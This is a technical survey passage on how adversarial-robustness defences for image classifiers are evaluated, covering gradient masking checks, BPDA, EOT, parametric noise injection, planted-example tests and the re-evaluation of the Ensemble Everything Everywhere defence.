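The attack needs only the model's predicted labels. It undoes changes that aren't needed to cause the error, but it may miss a smaller set of changes elsewhere in the image, so Schott and colleagues ran it ten times per image.

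The table shows the median size of the smallest change that caused an error. The first two columns of figures give $L_2$ lengths, and the last two give numbers of pixels.

| Classifier | Gaussian noise | All $L_2$ attacks | Salt-and-pepper noise | Pointwise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.2 | 1.1 | 44 | 9 |
| Network with black-and-white input | 3.4 | 0.9 | 44 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | none for most images | 1.5 | 161 | 10 |
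| Adversarially trained network | 5.4 | 1.4 | 13.5 | 4 |
| ABS with black-and-white input | 5.6 | 1.3 | 158.5 | 36.5 |
| ABS | 10.9 | 2.3 | 182.5 | 22 |

Gaussian noise did not always produce a median, but where it did, the median was roughly four to five times as large as that from the combined attacks. With the $L_2$ length limited to 1.5, the ordinary network kept 96% accuracy under Gaussian noise but only 8% under the combined attacks.

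Noise also gave a misleading ranking. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the nearest-neighbour classifier looked almost four times as robust as the ordinary network, but there was hardly any difference between them under the Pointwise attack. The two versions of ABS also swapped places between the two rankings. The noise ranking did correctly place the adversarially trained network last when an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. With up to 12 pixels changed, its accuracy was 56% under the noise and 0% under the Pointwise attack.

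One result in the study shows how noise can reveal a failing gradient attack. DeepFool uses gradients to step towards the nearest decision boundary, treating the boundaries as flat. On the ordinary network, it found errors at a median distance of 1.2, compared with 5.2 for Gaussian noise. On the adversarially trained network, its median was 9.0, compared with 5.4 for noise. A gradient attack should not need larger changes than random noise. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, found errors on the same network at 1.4.

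Only the comparison of full distances revealed the problem. A test at a single limit would have missed it. With changes of up to 1.5, DeepFool left 91% accuracy and Gaussian noise left 96%, so DeepFool appeared to work better than noise.

To test a randomised ensemble, the Pointwise attack needs to query each candidate image several times before deciding whether to keep a restored pixel. With only one query, it could restore a pixel that the error depends on and keep it because the ensemble happened to draw a member that still gives the wrong label. Most members might then classify the image correctly.

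### Noise in studies of ensembles

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained the members of an ensemble to agree on clean images and disagree on noisy ones. For $N$ members, their training loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{n}L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_n(x),y)+\lambda\binom N2^{-1}\sum_{n<m}s_n(\tilde x)\cdot s_m(\tilde x),$$

where $\tilde x$ is a noisy copy of the image and $s_n$ is the list of probabilities from member $n$. The second term is large when members give high probability to the same label. At test time, the ensemble flags an image as adversarial if its members disagree too much.

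Bagnall and colleagues used uniform noise, not Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise. They trained the CIFAR-10 ensemble with changes of up to 0.03 per value and tested it with changes of up to 0.02, using the same algorithm for both. The table gives results for five members. Accuracy covers all images, including those the ensemble flagged.

| CIFAR-10 images | Mean $L_2$ change | Accuracy | Flagged as adversarial |
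|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 81.6% | 4.6% |
| Uniform noise | 0.6 | 76.9% | 39.2% |
| DeepFool, white-box | 0.03 | 37.5% | 42.6% |
| BIM, white-box | 1.0 | 8.0% | 48.8% |

The noise was about 20 times as large as the DeepFool changes but lowered the ensemble's accuracy by fewer than 5 points, while DeepFool lowered it by 44. A reader who saw only the accuracy under noise would think that small changes barely affected the ensemble.

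Bagnall and colleagues used the noise mainly to measure false alarms, and it was a sensible test for that. The ensemble flagged 39.2% of the noisy images, although none were adversarial. It flagged almost the same share of DeepFool images, so it could hardly tell the two apart. They chose the noise level to be harmless, since more noise caused many errors on CIFAR-10, so the 76.9% is partly a result of that choice.

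Other ensembles use noise in the defence itself. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used FGSM and eight steps of BIM to test ensembles of ten classifiers, including one ensemble whose members trained on images with small Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the BIM steps added up to exactly the limit of 0.02, which left no room to correct a step in the wrong direction. The original evaluation of ADP had a similar limitation.

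Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used both Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise to train denoisers, networks that learn to restore a clean image from a corrupted one. Several denoisers process each image before it reaches the classifier. In an example with one CIFAR-10 image and six attacks, the Gaussian denoiser restored the correct label three times and the salt-and-pepper denoiser five times. With one MNIST image, the Gaussian denoiser did so four times and the salt-and-pepper denoiser three. The denoisers evidently learned different things from the two noises, which is useful for an ensemble. But a test with either noise would mainly measure how well the denoisers had learned their training task. The study also considered only black-box attackers.

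*CEAR* trains every member of its ensemble on images with Gaussian noise, and deliberately masks the gradients by adding noise to the members' logits at test time. The training should raise accuracy in Gaussian noise, and the noisy logits should raise accuracy under ordinary gradient attacks. Good results on both tests would therefore be weak evidence of worst-case robustness, even though the Gaussian noise test uses no gradients.

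## Checks for gradient masking and the defences that pass them wrongly

Random noise exposes a failing gradient attack only when errors are common close to the image. Most other checks for gradient masking compare attacks with one another and look for results that should not occur if the gradient attack works. Such a result is good evidence of masking, but papers often wrongly treat its absence as evidence of robustness.

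### Five warning signs

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

1. A single-step attack beats a multi-step attack. If PGD does worse than FGSM at the same limit, it has probably become stuck. Comparing the two image by image is more sensitive than comparing averages.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the reversal already seen in Inception v3 and ADP. The tester compares PGD with transferred examples and with an attack that uses only the outputs.
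3. An attack with no limit leaves some accuracy. Such an attacker could replace the picture with one from another class, so accuracy should be zero. The tester sets $\varepsilon$ to the full range of pixel values, and any remaining accuracy means that the search failed where success was certainly possible.
4. Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, a check covered in the previous section. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more samples.
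5. A larger limit does not make the attack more successful. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so accuracy should fall as the limit grows. A flat or rising curve means that the attack is not using the extra room.

The fifth check requires a step size that grows with the limit, or the attack may run out of steps before reaching it. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) used 20 steps of $2.5\varepsilon/20$, which is enough to cross the allowed range at any limit. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found the fifth sign in a network trained on voting data, where Auto-PGD's success rate did not rise steadily as the limit grew. The cause was numerical instability in floating-point arithmetic.

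### Backward-pass approximation

Once a sign of gradient masking appears, the tester has to repair the attack. If a component without a usable derivative causes the masking, the usual repair is BPDA, the backward-pass approximation mentioned in connection with EMPIR. Athalye and colleagues introduced it in the same paper.

Suppose a defence reduces the number of colour levels in an image, an operation written $g$, before an ordinary classifier $f$ labels it. Rounding has no useful derivative, but it barely changes the image, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

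$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

At each step, the attack rounds the current image $\hat x$, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to change the unrounded image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. If $g$ changes the image a lot, the attacker needs a differentiable function that resembles $g$ more closely than the identity function does.

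The attack must still use the real defence to compute the prediction. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation for the prediction, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

The thermometer encoding defence replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. Examples transferred from another adversarially trained network lowered this to 67%, which is the second warning sign. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the jumps in the encoding with ramps when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. They measured 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoded network probably did worse because it had trained against a weak attack.

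Seven of the nine defences from the 2018 conference, including thermometer encoding, relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely, leaving them with between 0% and 9% accuracy when used without adversarial training. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network. Their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. They could not reduce accuracy below the claimed levels for the other two defences, which both used forms of adversarial training.

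An attack on a voting ensemble can use BPDA in the same way. It counts the real votes but differentiates the averaged probabilities, which may be saturated.

### Parametric noise injection

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking. A defence called parametric noise injection (PNI) provided a counterexample. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, added Gaussian noise to a network's weights or internal signals and let adversarial training set its strength. For a weight or signal $v_i$, the network uses

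$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_i\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values in that layer and $\alpha_i$ is learned. They reported better accuracy under FGSM, PGD, transfer attacks and several others.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks to classify 100 ImageNet classes and DeiT-S networks to classify all 1,000, with and without PNI. They attacked the networks using ten-step PGD with five restarts, then repeated the attacks with EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The figures are for noise in the weights, with one learned noise strength per layer.

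| Network and limit | No PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

For ResNet-50 at 4/255, an apparent gain of almost 10 points over adversarial training alone became a loss of more than 6 under EOT. The same reversal occurred in all 16 tested combinations of network, limit and noise placement. The networks kept substantial robustness under EOT, but no more than adversarial training alone had provided.

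Popovic and colleagues rely on PNI's original evaluation for the claim that it shows none of the five signs. Their own results agree on the first sign, since the PNI network at 4/255 had 60.6% accuracy under PGD without EOT and 71.2% under FGSM.

PNI probably passed because its noise weakened PGD without stopping it. A weakened attack can still improve with more steps and larger perturbation limits, and it can still outperform a black-box attack. The five signs can reveal an attack that has failed badly enough to behave strangely, but they are much less likely to reveal one that merely finds fewer adversarial examples than it should.

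### The checklist as proof

Defence papers still use the checklist as a test that a defence can pass. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) trains networks whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, and removes the largest component of each gradient before updating the weights. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy under seven-step PGD from 0.03% to 31.4% without adversarial training. The paper marks all five signs as passed, citing as evidence that PGD beats FGSM, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, accuracy reaches 0% in several settings as the perturbation limit grows, and accuracy levels off as PGD takes more steps.

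These checks are sensible, but an attack that follows a poor gradient can level off too. The risk is greater than usual for spiking networks, because a pulse has no useful derivative and gradient attacks have to approximate one. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended spiking networks of one design resisted attacks about as well as several leading defences, and links this to sparse gradients. PGD leaves a pixel unchanged when its gradient is exactly zero, so a stronger test would try other approximations of the derivative and attacks that need no gradient.

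The second example is more thorough. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a module called A3 that rescales a network's internal signals. To check that A3 did not rely on obfuscated gradients, they showed that accuracy fell with more PGD steps and larger perturbation limits, and that the Square attack was weaker than the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack. They also reported full AutoAttack results. The table gives results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including a version of A3 with a simpler all-or-nothing mask.

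| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| A3, all-or-nothing mask | 50.1% | 46.8% |
| A3, standard mask | 57.0% | 47.3% |

A3's gain shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack. The standard mask beats the simpler one by about 7 points under PGD but by only half a point under AutoAttack, which suggests that it mostly makes PGD less effective. The three checks did not reveal this. The remaining 3 points may be real robustness, but the formula for the standard mask includes random numbers, so if the module still draws them at test time, the evaluation also needs EOT.

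*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* likewise concludes from such checks that its defence does not obfuscate gradients, though it also attacks the defence using the defence's own training loss. The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) finds no single procedure to check for gradient masking that works for deterministic models, randomised models and newer kinds of system.

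### Testing the gradient directly

A tester can check whether a computed gradient is correct by moving the image a small distance $\eta$ in a direction $v$ and measuring how much the loss changes:

$$v^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\;\approx\;\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

A large mismatch suggests that the gradient is wrong or that the loss is very jagged. A 2025 defence called *DRIFT*, unrelated to the attack on robots that shares its name, used this check with ten random directions per image. It reported a median gradient length of 1.67 and typical mismatches between 0.001 and 0.01, and concluded that its gradients were not masked.

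In an image with many pixels, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For a 224×224 colour image and a gradient of length 1.67, the typical slope along such a direction is only about 0.004. If the mismatches are absolute differences, they are therefore about as large as the slopes. Checking along the gradient would be more informative.

Even a perfect match would only show that the gradient describes the loss close to the image. In the earlier example of two members with leads of 8 and 1, the gradient is correct but still points PGD away from the adversarial example.

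*Keep It Real* (2025) tests whether a gradient is useful to an attack by replacing it with random noise. The defence compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. For one compression model, the attack did about as well with random noise in place of that model's gradient as with the real gradient, so the gradient had given almost no help. This control requires only one extra run of the attack, but it would probably miss a partly useful gradient like PNI's.

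### Plots of the loss along two directions

A plot of the loss can show whether the surface around an image is smooth, flat or jagged. The method has four steps:

1. Run an attack, and let $v_1$ be the direction from the original image to the attack's final image.
2. Choose a second direction, $v_2$, often at random.
3. Compute the loss $L(x+av_1+bv_2,\,y)$ for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$.
4. Plot the loss as height above the grid.

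A grid of 41 by 41 points needs 1,681 predictions per image and no gradients, so plotting a few images takes little compute. For a randomised model, the tester has to fix the random draws or average over many, or differences between draws will appear as bumps in the surface.

A jagged plot of the loss surface is a good reason to distrust PGD, but a smooth one is only weak evidence against gradient masking, because it covers just two directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space of CIFAR-10. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) nevertheless presents its defence's smoother surface as showing that the defence works against gradient attacks. An ensemble whose loss slopes smoothly in a direction that doesn't help the attack could produce the same plot.

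*Keep It Real* uses plots more cautiously, to compare two versions of a defence. The version with more realistic reconstructions was more accurate under attack, and its plotted surface was no more irregular than the other's. This makes extra gradient masking a less likely explanation for the higher accuracy, although the plots suggested that both versions masked gradients to some extent.

The choice of $v_2$ can make a plot much more useful. If a transfer attack has found an adversarial example that PGD missed, pointing $v_2$ towards that example shows how the loss changes between PGD's path and the high-loss region around the example. The re-evaluation of a 2024 ensemble defence, discussed in the next section, also uses loss plots.

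### Planting an adversarial example

None of the checks so far can measure how many adversarial examples an attack misses, because nobody knows how many exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by altering the classifier so that each test image certainly has one. The test keeps every layer of the network except the last and, for each image, proceeds as follows:

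1. Draw many random points inside the limit (usually 999) and one point on its edge, at a corner of the allowed range.
2. Run all of these points through the network up to the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, one for the original image and the inner points and the other for the edge point. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Shift the new decision boundary very close to the edge point, so that few other changes cross it, and scale the logits to match the original network's range.
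5. Run the original attack on the new classifier with the original settings.

The edge point is an adversarial example by construction, so a strong attack should succeed on nearly every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try random points, because a test that random guessing can pass is no use for judging the attack. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never does so fails the test. If random guessing succeeds about as often once the test is that easy, the attack is probably poor.

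The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 flawed defences, including the error-correcting-code ensemble. One defence had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code let part of the network keep adjusting to the attacked images. Fixing this and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the attack's success rate on the planted example to 100% and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

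The two misses had different causes. For one defence, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. The other miss was the EMPIR ensemble, where the attack passed the test perfectly. In EMPIR's original evaluation, the attack moved images away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected images that the ensemble had already misclassified. The test missed this error because the refitted classifier labels every original image correctly.

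A failed test means the attack can probably be improved, even if it has already broken the defence. Four of the stronger attacks that had exposed flawed defences still scored below 95%.

The study took about 2,500 GPU hours to test 13 defences on 512 images each. For each image, the test requires about a thousand passes through the network and the training of one small layer, in addition to the attack itself. It also needs adapting when the last layer is unusual. For the error-correcting-code ensemble, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the original outputs with newly trained two-label outputs.

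With other ensembles, the tester should refit each member's last layer and keep the original combining rule. A single new layer on top of all the members would replace the rule, so the test would miss any masking the rule causes. The test may still be too easy, because all the members change their labels at the same planted point. An attack that follows only one member could find that point but miss changes that must mislead several members in different ways.

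### Indicators of attack failure

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) monitor the attack as it runs, using six indicators that are each linked to a fix.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, very close to the image | Averaging, as in EOT |
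| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for 1% or more of the improvement in the loss | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit | A different loss |

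For the second indicator, the program computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and $L_1,\dots,L_s$ at $s=100$ random points within a distance of 0.001, and calculates

$$V(x)=\min\Big(\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\,1\Big).$$

$V$ averaged 0.0006 for an adversarially trained network and 0.41 for k-winners-take-all, whose loss changes abruptly over tiny distances. It reached 1 for a defence that transforms images at random. $V$ would probably have flagged PNI too, because fresh noise changes the loss on every run.

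Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries, including Foolbox and Torchattacks, returned the last image the attack produced even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Against the k-winners-take-all defence, this discarded successful adversarial examples for 23% of images.

At least one indicator triggered for the original evaluation of each of the seven re-examined defences. One of these was ADP, which was originally evaluated with a ten-step attack. The indicator for incomplete optimisation checks the last ten steps of an attack, so it covered ADP's whole attack and was almost certain to trigger.

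The indicators take little compute, since three of them use only ten images and the others mostly reuse information that the attack has already produced. They are harder to interpret when the defence may be sound. In a further test, the last indicator triggered for all six published robust networks, and Pintor and colleagues called those evaluations unreliable. For five of the six, however, it triggered on two to five of the ten images, and an attack's failure with no limit on the perturbation does not show how much accuracy would fall at a limit of 8/255.

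Pintor and colleagues stress that triggering none of the six indicators rules out only known problems. The two-member ensemble with leads of 8 and 1 would trigger none of them, yet PGD misses the adversarial example within the perturbation limit. The ensemble's gradient exists, its loss is smooth, PGD converges when run on the real model, and an attack with no perturbation limit succeeds.

### Adapting the checks to an ensemble

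An ensemble lets the tester change one part of the model at a time and see whether the attack improves. Each attack below produces images that the tester then submits to the *unchanged* ensemble:

1. Attack each member alone. If this fools the ensemble on images that survived the full attack, the full attack has failed on them.
2. Replace the combining rule with a plain average of the members' logits, and attack that. This removes votes, medians and saturated probabilities from the gradient.
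3. Fix the random draws, if there are any, so that every step of the attack faces the same model.
4. Compare the results image by image with the original attack, and keep the lowest accuracy for each image.

The first comparison would have exposed most of the error in the evaluation of boosted adversarial training. If the members are easy to fool separately but the ensemble resists all the images that fool them, the result is inconclusive, because a different change to an image might still fool enough members at once.

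In the second comparison, the relevant result is the original classifier's accuracy on adversarial examples made against the plain average. The average's own accuracy is not a substitute, because the average is a different classifier and may really be more or less robust than the original. The attack also needs a loss that large logits do not saturate, such as the Carlini–Wagner loss. Otherwise, averaging raw logits can weaken the attack, as it did for Philippon and Gagné's ordinary ensemble of sixteen networks.

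Fixing the random draws shows how much the randomness hinders the attack. If accuracy is far lower with fixed draws than with random ones, the next attack should use expectation over transformation (EOT). To measure the defence's robust accuracy, the tester has to score the adversarial images on fresh draws rather than the fixed ones, because a real attacker cannot know the draws in advance.

Attacking only a few fixed random draws can also make a defence look stronger than it is. One defence randomly resizes and pads images. In its original evaluation, the strongest attack targeted a small set of fixed patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. Optimising over the full range of patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

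Running the original attack and these comparisons takes only about four times the compute of the original attack alone. Each step against the whole ensemble computes a gradient for every member, so attacking all the members separately takes about as much compute as one more full run. The plain average adds another run, and the fixed draw adds at most one more.

These comparisons can all fail when the masking is inside the ensemble's members, as with the denoising front ends of Boytsov and colleagues. The tester therefore also needs adversarial examples from models without the suspect component, or from separately trained copies.

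## The re-evaluation of the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to rival the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. They reported 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. A team of attackers later reduced the accuracy of a version of the defence to 10.9%. They had first published an even lower figure, which resulted from a bug in their code.

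### Many copies and many layers

The defence first shrinks copies of each 32×32 image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, enlarges them to the original size, and stacks them with a full-resolution copy. The network therefore receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan modelled this on the small involuntary movements of the eye.

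The defence then takes a prediction from every layer of the network, forming a "self-ensemble". Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the internal signals of each layer to make these predictions. They had noticed that an attack on the final output hardly affects predictions from the earlier layers. If the attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still mostly predict "dog". Attacks therefore transfer poorly between members of the ensemble, but this gives little protection against an attack aimed at all the layers together.

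The strongest version combines three such self-ensembles from separate training runs.

### CrossMax by hand

A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. Its purpose is to stop one overconfident member from deciding the outcome, which can happen when an ensemble averages logits. It has three steps:

1. For each member, subtract its highest logit from all of its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest of the resulting scores across the members.
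3. For each class, output the $k$-th highest score, or the median if the members are about equally good.

Suppose three layers classify a picture of a cat after an attack has fooled the last one.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5.7 | 1 |

The scores below are in the order cat, dog, truck. Averaging the logits gives dog, because the late layer outweighs the other two. CrossMax subtracts 4, 5 and 12 from the three rows, then 0, 0 and −3 from the three columns.

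| Layer | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Middle | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −3, −2 |
| Late | −12, 0, −10 | −12, 0, −7 |
| Second highest | – | 0, −1, −2 |

With $k=2$, the answer is cat. Taking the highest score would be useless because step 2 makes it zero for every class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan mention both $k=2$ and $k=3$ for layers. The choice matters little, with a difference of about 1–2% in ETH-DISCO's independent reproduction, *self ensembling resnet152*.

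The same arithmetic hinders a gradient attack. Cat's final score is a logit minus itself, so its derivative is zero. Dog's final score is the early layer's dog logit minus its cat logit. The gradient of cat's lead over dog therefore comes from the early layer alone, and gives PGD no information about how to change the outputs of the other two layers. If another layer comes to hold the second-highest score as the image changes, the gradient jumps to that layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. But these jumps may only make adversarial examples harder to find, without removing them.

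### The AutoAttack results

The next table gives the published accuracy at 8/255. "Light" adversarial training means a few epochs on FGSM examples.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, light adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, light adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with stacked copies | 41.4% | 46.9% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Self-ensemble of its layers | 53.1% | 67.9% | 46.3% | 47.9% |
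| Three self-ensembles | 71.9% | 78.1% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Best RobustBench entry at the time | – | 73.7% | – | 42.7% |

These numbers were impressive, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan had taken some care over them. They used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models and did not tune the defence against it. However, that version contains only gradient attacks, and even the full AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of such models, as it did for the randomised ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues. Most of the results come from 128 images, and those for the CIFAR-100 ensembles come from 512.

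The measured accuracy also depends on how the attack is scored. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fed the attacked images back into the model and measured its accuracy on them. AutoAttack itself reported lower accuracy, 68.8% instead of 71.9% for the best CIFAR-10 ensemble without adversarial training and 21.9% instead of 41.4% for the single network. This is probably because AutoAttack counts an attack as successful after one wrong prediction, while a new random draw often gives the right label again. Scoring on new draws is correct for an attacker with a single attempt. But if the attack stops after one prediction that is wrong by chance, the images it returns may be only weakly adversarial.

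Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered gradient masking. They replaced the second-highest score in step 3 with an average on an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 self-ensemble, and accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a much larger drop. This argument is weak because the modified model kept the random copies and the first two steps of CrossMax, so other sources of masking remained. They also measured only the modified model's accuracy and did not test the original defence on the images made against the modified model.

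### Gradients that look like the target class

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also offered visual evidence for the defence. Attacks on an ordinary network usually add what looks like noise, but attacks on this defence made changes that people could interpret. An attack meant to get a pear classified as an apple drew an edge that divided the pear into two apples, and one meant to get a cloud classified as a mountain used the white of the cloud as snow. Gradient steps starting from a plain grey image also produced recognisable pictures for CIFAR-100's classes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model will be robust if adversarial attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

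Robust networks tend to have such readable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under both adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an image. The case for the defence depends on the converse, that readable gradients imply robustness, and this implication is much weaker.

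Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a reason. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all pixel grids, which they treat as a curved surface, or manifold. They split random noise $u$ into a part along this surface and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ that leads away from it, and compare how strongly each affects a model's output $f$:

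$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla f-\nabla_{\text{on}}f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

Here $\nabla_{\text{on}}f$ is the part of the gradient along the surface, and the approximation becomes exact as the noise shrinks. A small $\rho$ means the gradient points towards other realistic images, which is why it looks meaningful.

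$\rho$ does not depend on the length of the gradient. If the correct label leads by 2 and the lead has a gradient of length 1, the decision boundary is about 2 away. If the gradient is ten times as long, the boundary is about 0.2 away, yet $\rho$ can be the same in both cases. Srinivas and colleagues also found that training with noise is enough to lower a network's relative sensitivity to changes that lead off the surface. The Ensemble Everything Everywhere network trains on noisy copies, so readable gradients are to be expected.

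Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own paper gives a further reason for doubt. They optimised images to match a text in CLIP, a model that compares pictures with captions. A plain attack produced noise. Without changing the model, they got a recognisable view of Cambridge by adding random noise and shifts to the optimisation and building the change from several resolutions. The defence applies much the same operations inside the classifier, so these operations could also explain its readable gradients.

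Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the hypothesis most directly, in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, and concluded that they do. They trained networks to have readable gradients without showing them any perturbed images. For each image and each class, the training rewarded a gradient that pointed towards, for example, an average image of that class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ResNet-18 networks trained this way had 7.5% to 24.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, depending on the target for the gradients. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% and an adversarially trained one 37.6%. Readable gradients therefore brought some robustness, but far less than the 72% claimed for the ensemble.

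Attack images are also questionable evidence. The changes to the pear and the cloud could reach 128/255, sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255, so they show little about what happens within that limit. The attack also found these changes by following the gradient, and if a model masks its gradients, the worrying adversarial examples are the ones this method misses.

### Diagnosing the masking

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, three months after its publication. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences.

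The re-evaluation began with plots of the loss around an image, which showed a spiky surface. Fixing the random draws or averaging over many of them changed the surface, so at least part of the roughness comes from the randomness. Any bumps that remain with the draws fixed must come from the network or from CrossMax.

The re-evaluation also included Zimmermann and colleagues' test, which refits the last layer so that each image has a planted adversarial example. The pass rate was 60%, far below the usual pass mark of 95%.

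### From 61.8% to 10.9%

The attack then removed the obstacles one after another. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and each row builds on the one before.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with more steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a plain average | 32.6% |
| EOT added | 27.5% |
| Further adjustments | 11.3% |
| Best of both attacks on each image | 10.9% |

The largest drop, of 21 points, came from removing CrossMax from the gradient computation. The attack computes its images on a copy of the model that averages the layers' predictions, then tests them on the real defence. In the cat example, every layer would now contribute to every step. Adding EOT caused a further drop of only 5 points, but this split depends on the order of the changes, and EOT might have accounted for more of the total if the attackers had added it first.

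*Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, a short public script, tests the CrossMax rule on its own by applying it to ten networks without the noisy copies or the intermediate layers.

| PGD computed on | Accuracy of CrossMax | Accuracy of the plain ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CrossMax | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| The plain ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

In the right-hand column, the plain ensemble, which has no defence, classified 78.4% of the first set of images correctly, so PGD on CrossMax had produced few images that could fool even an undefended model. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported a much lower accuracy, about 17%, for CrossMax with ten networks. The script's documentation suggests that their stronger attack partly overcame the gradient masking.

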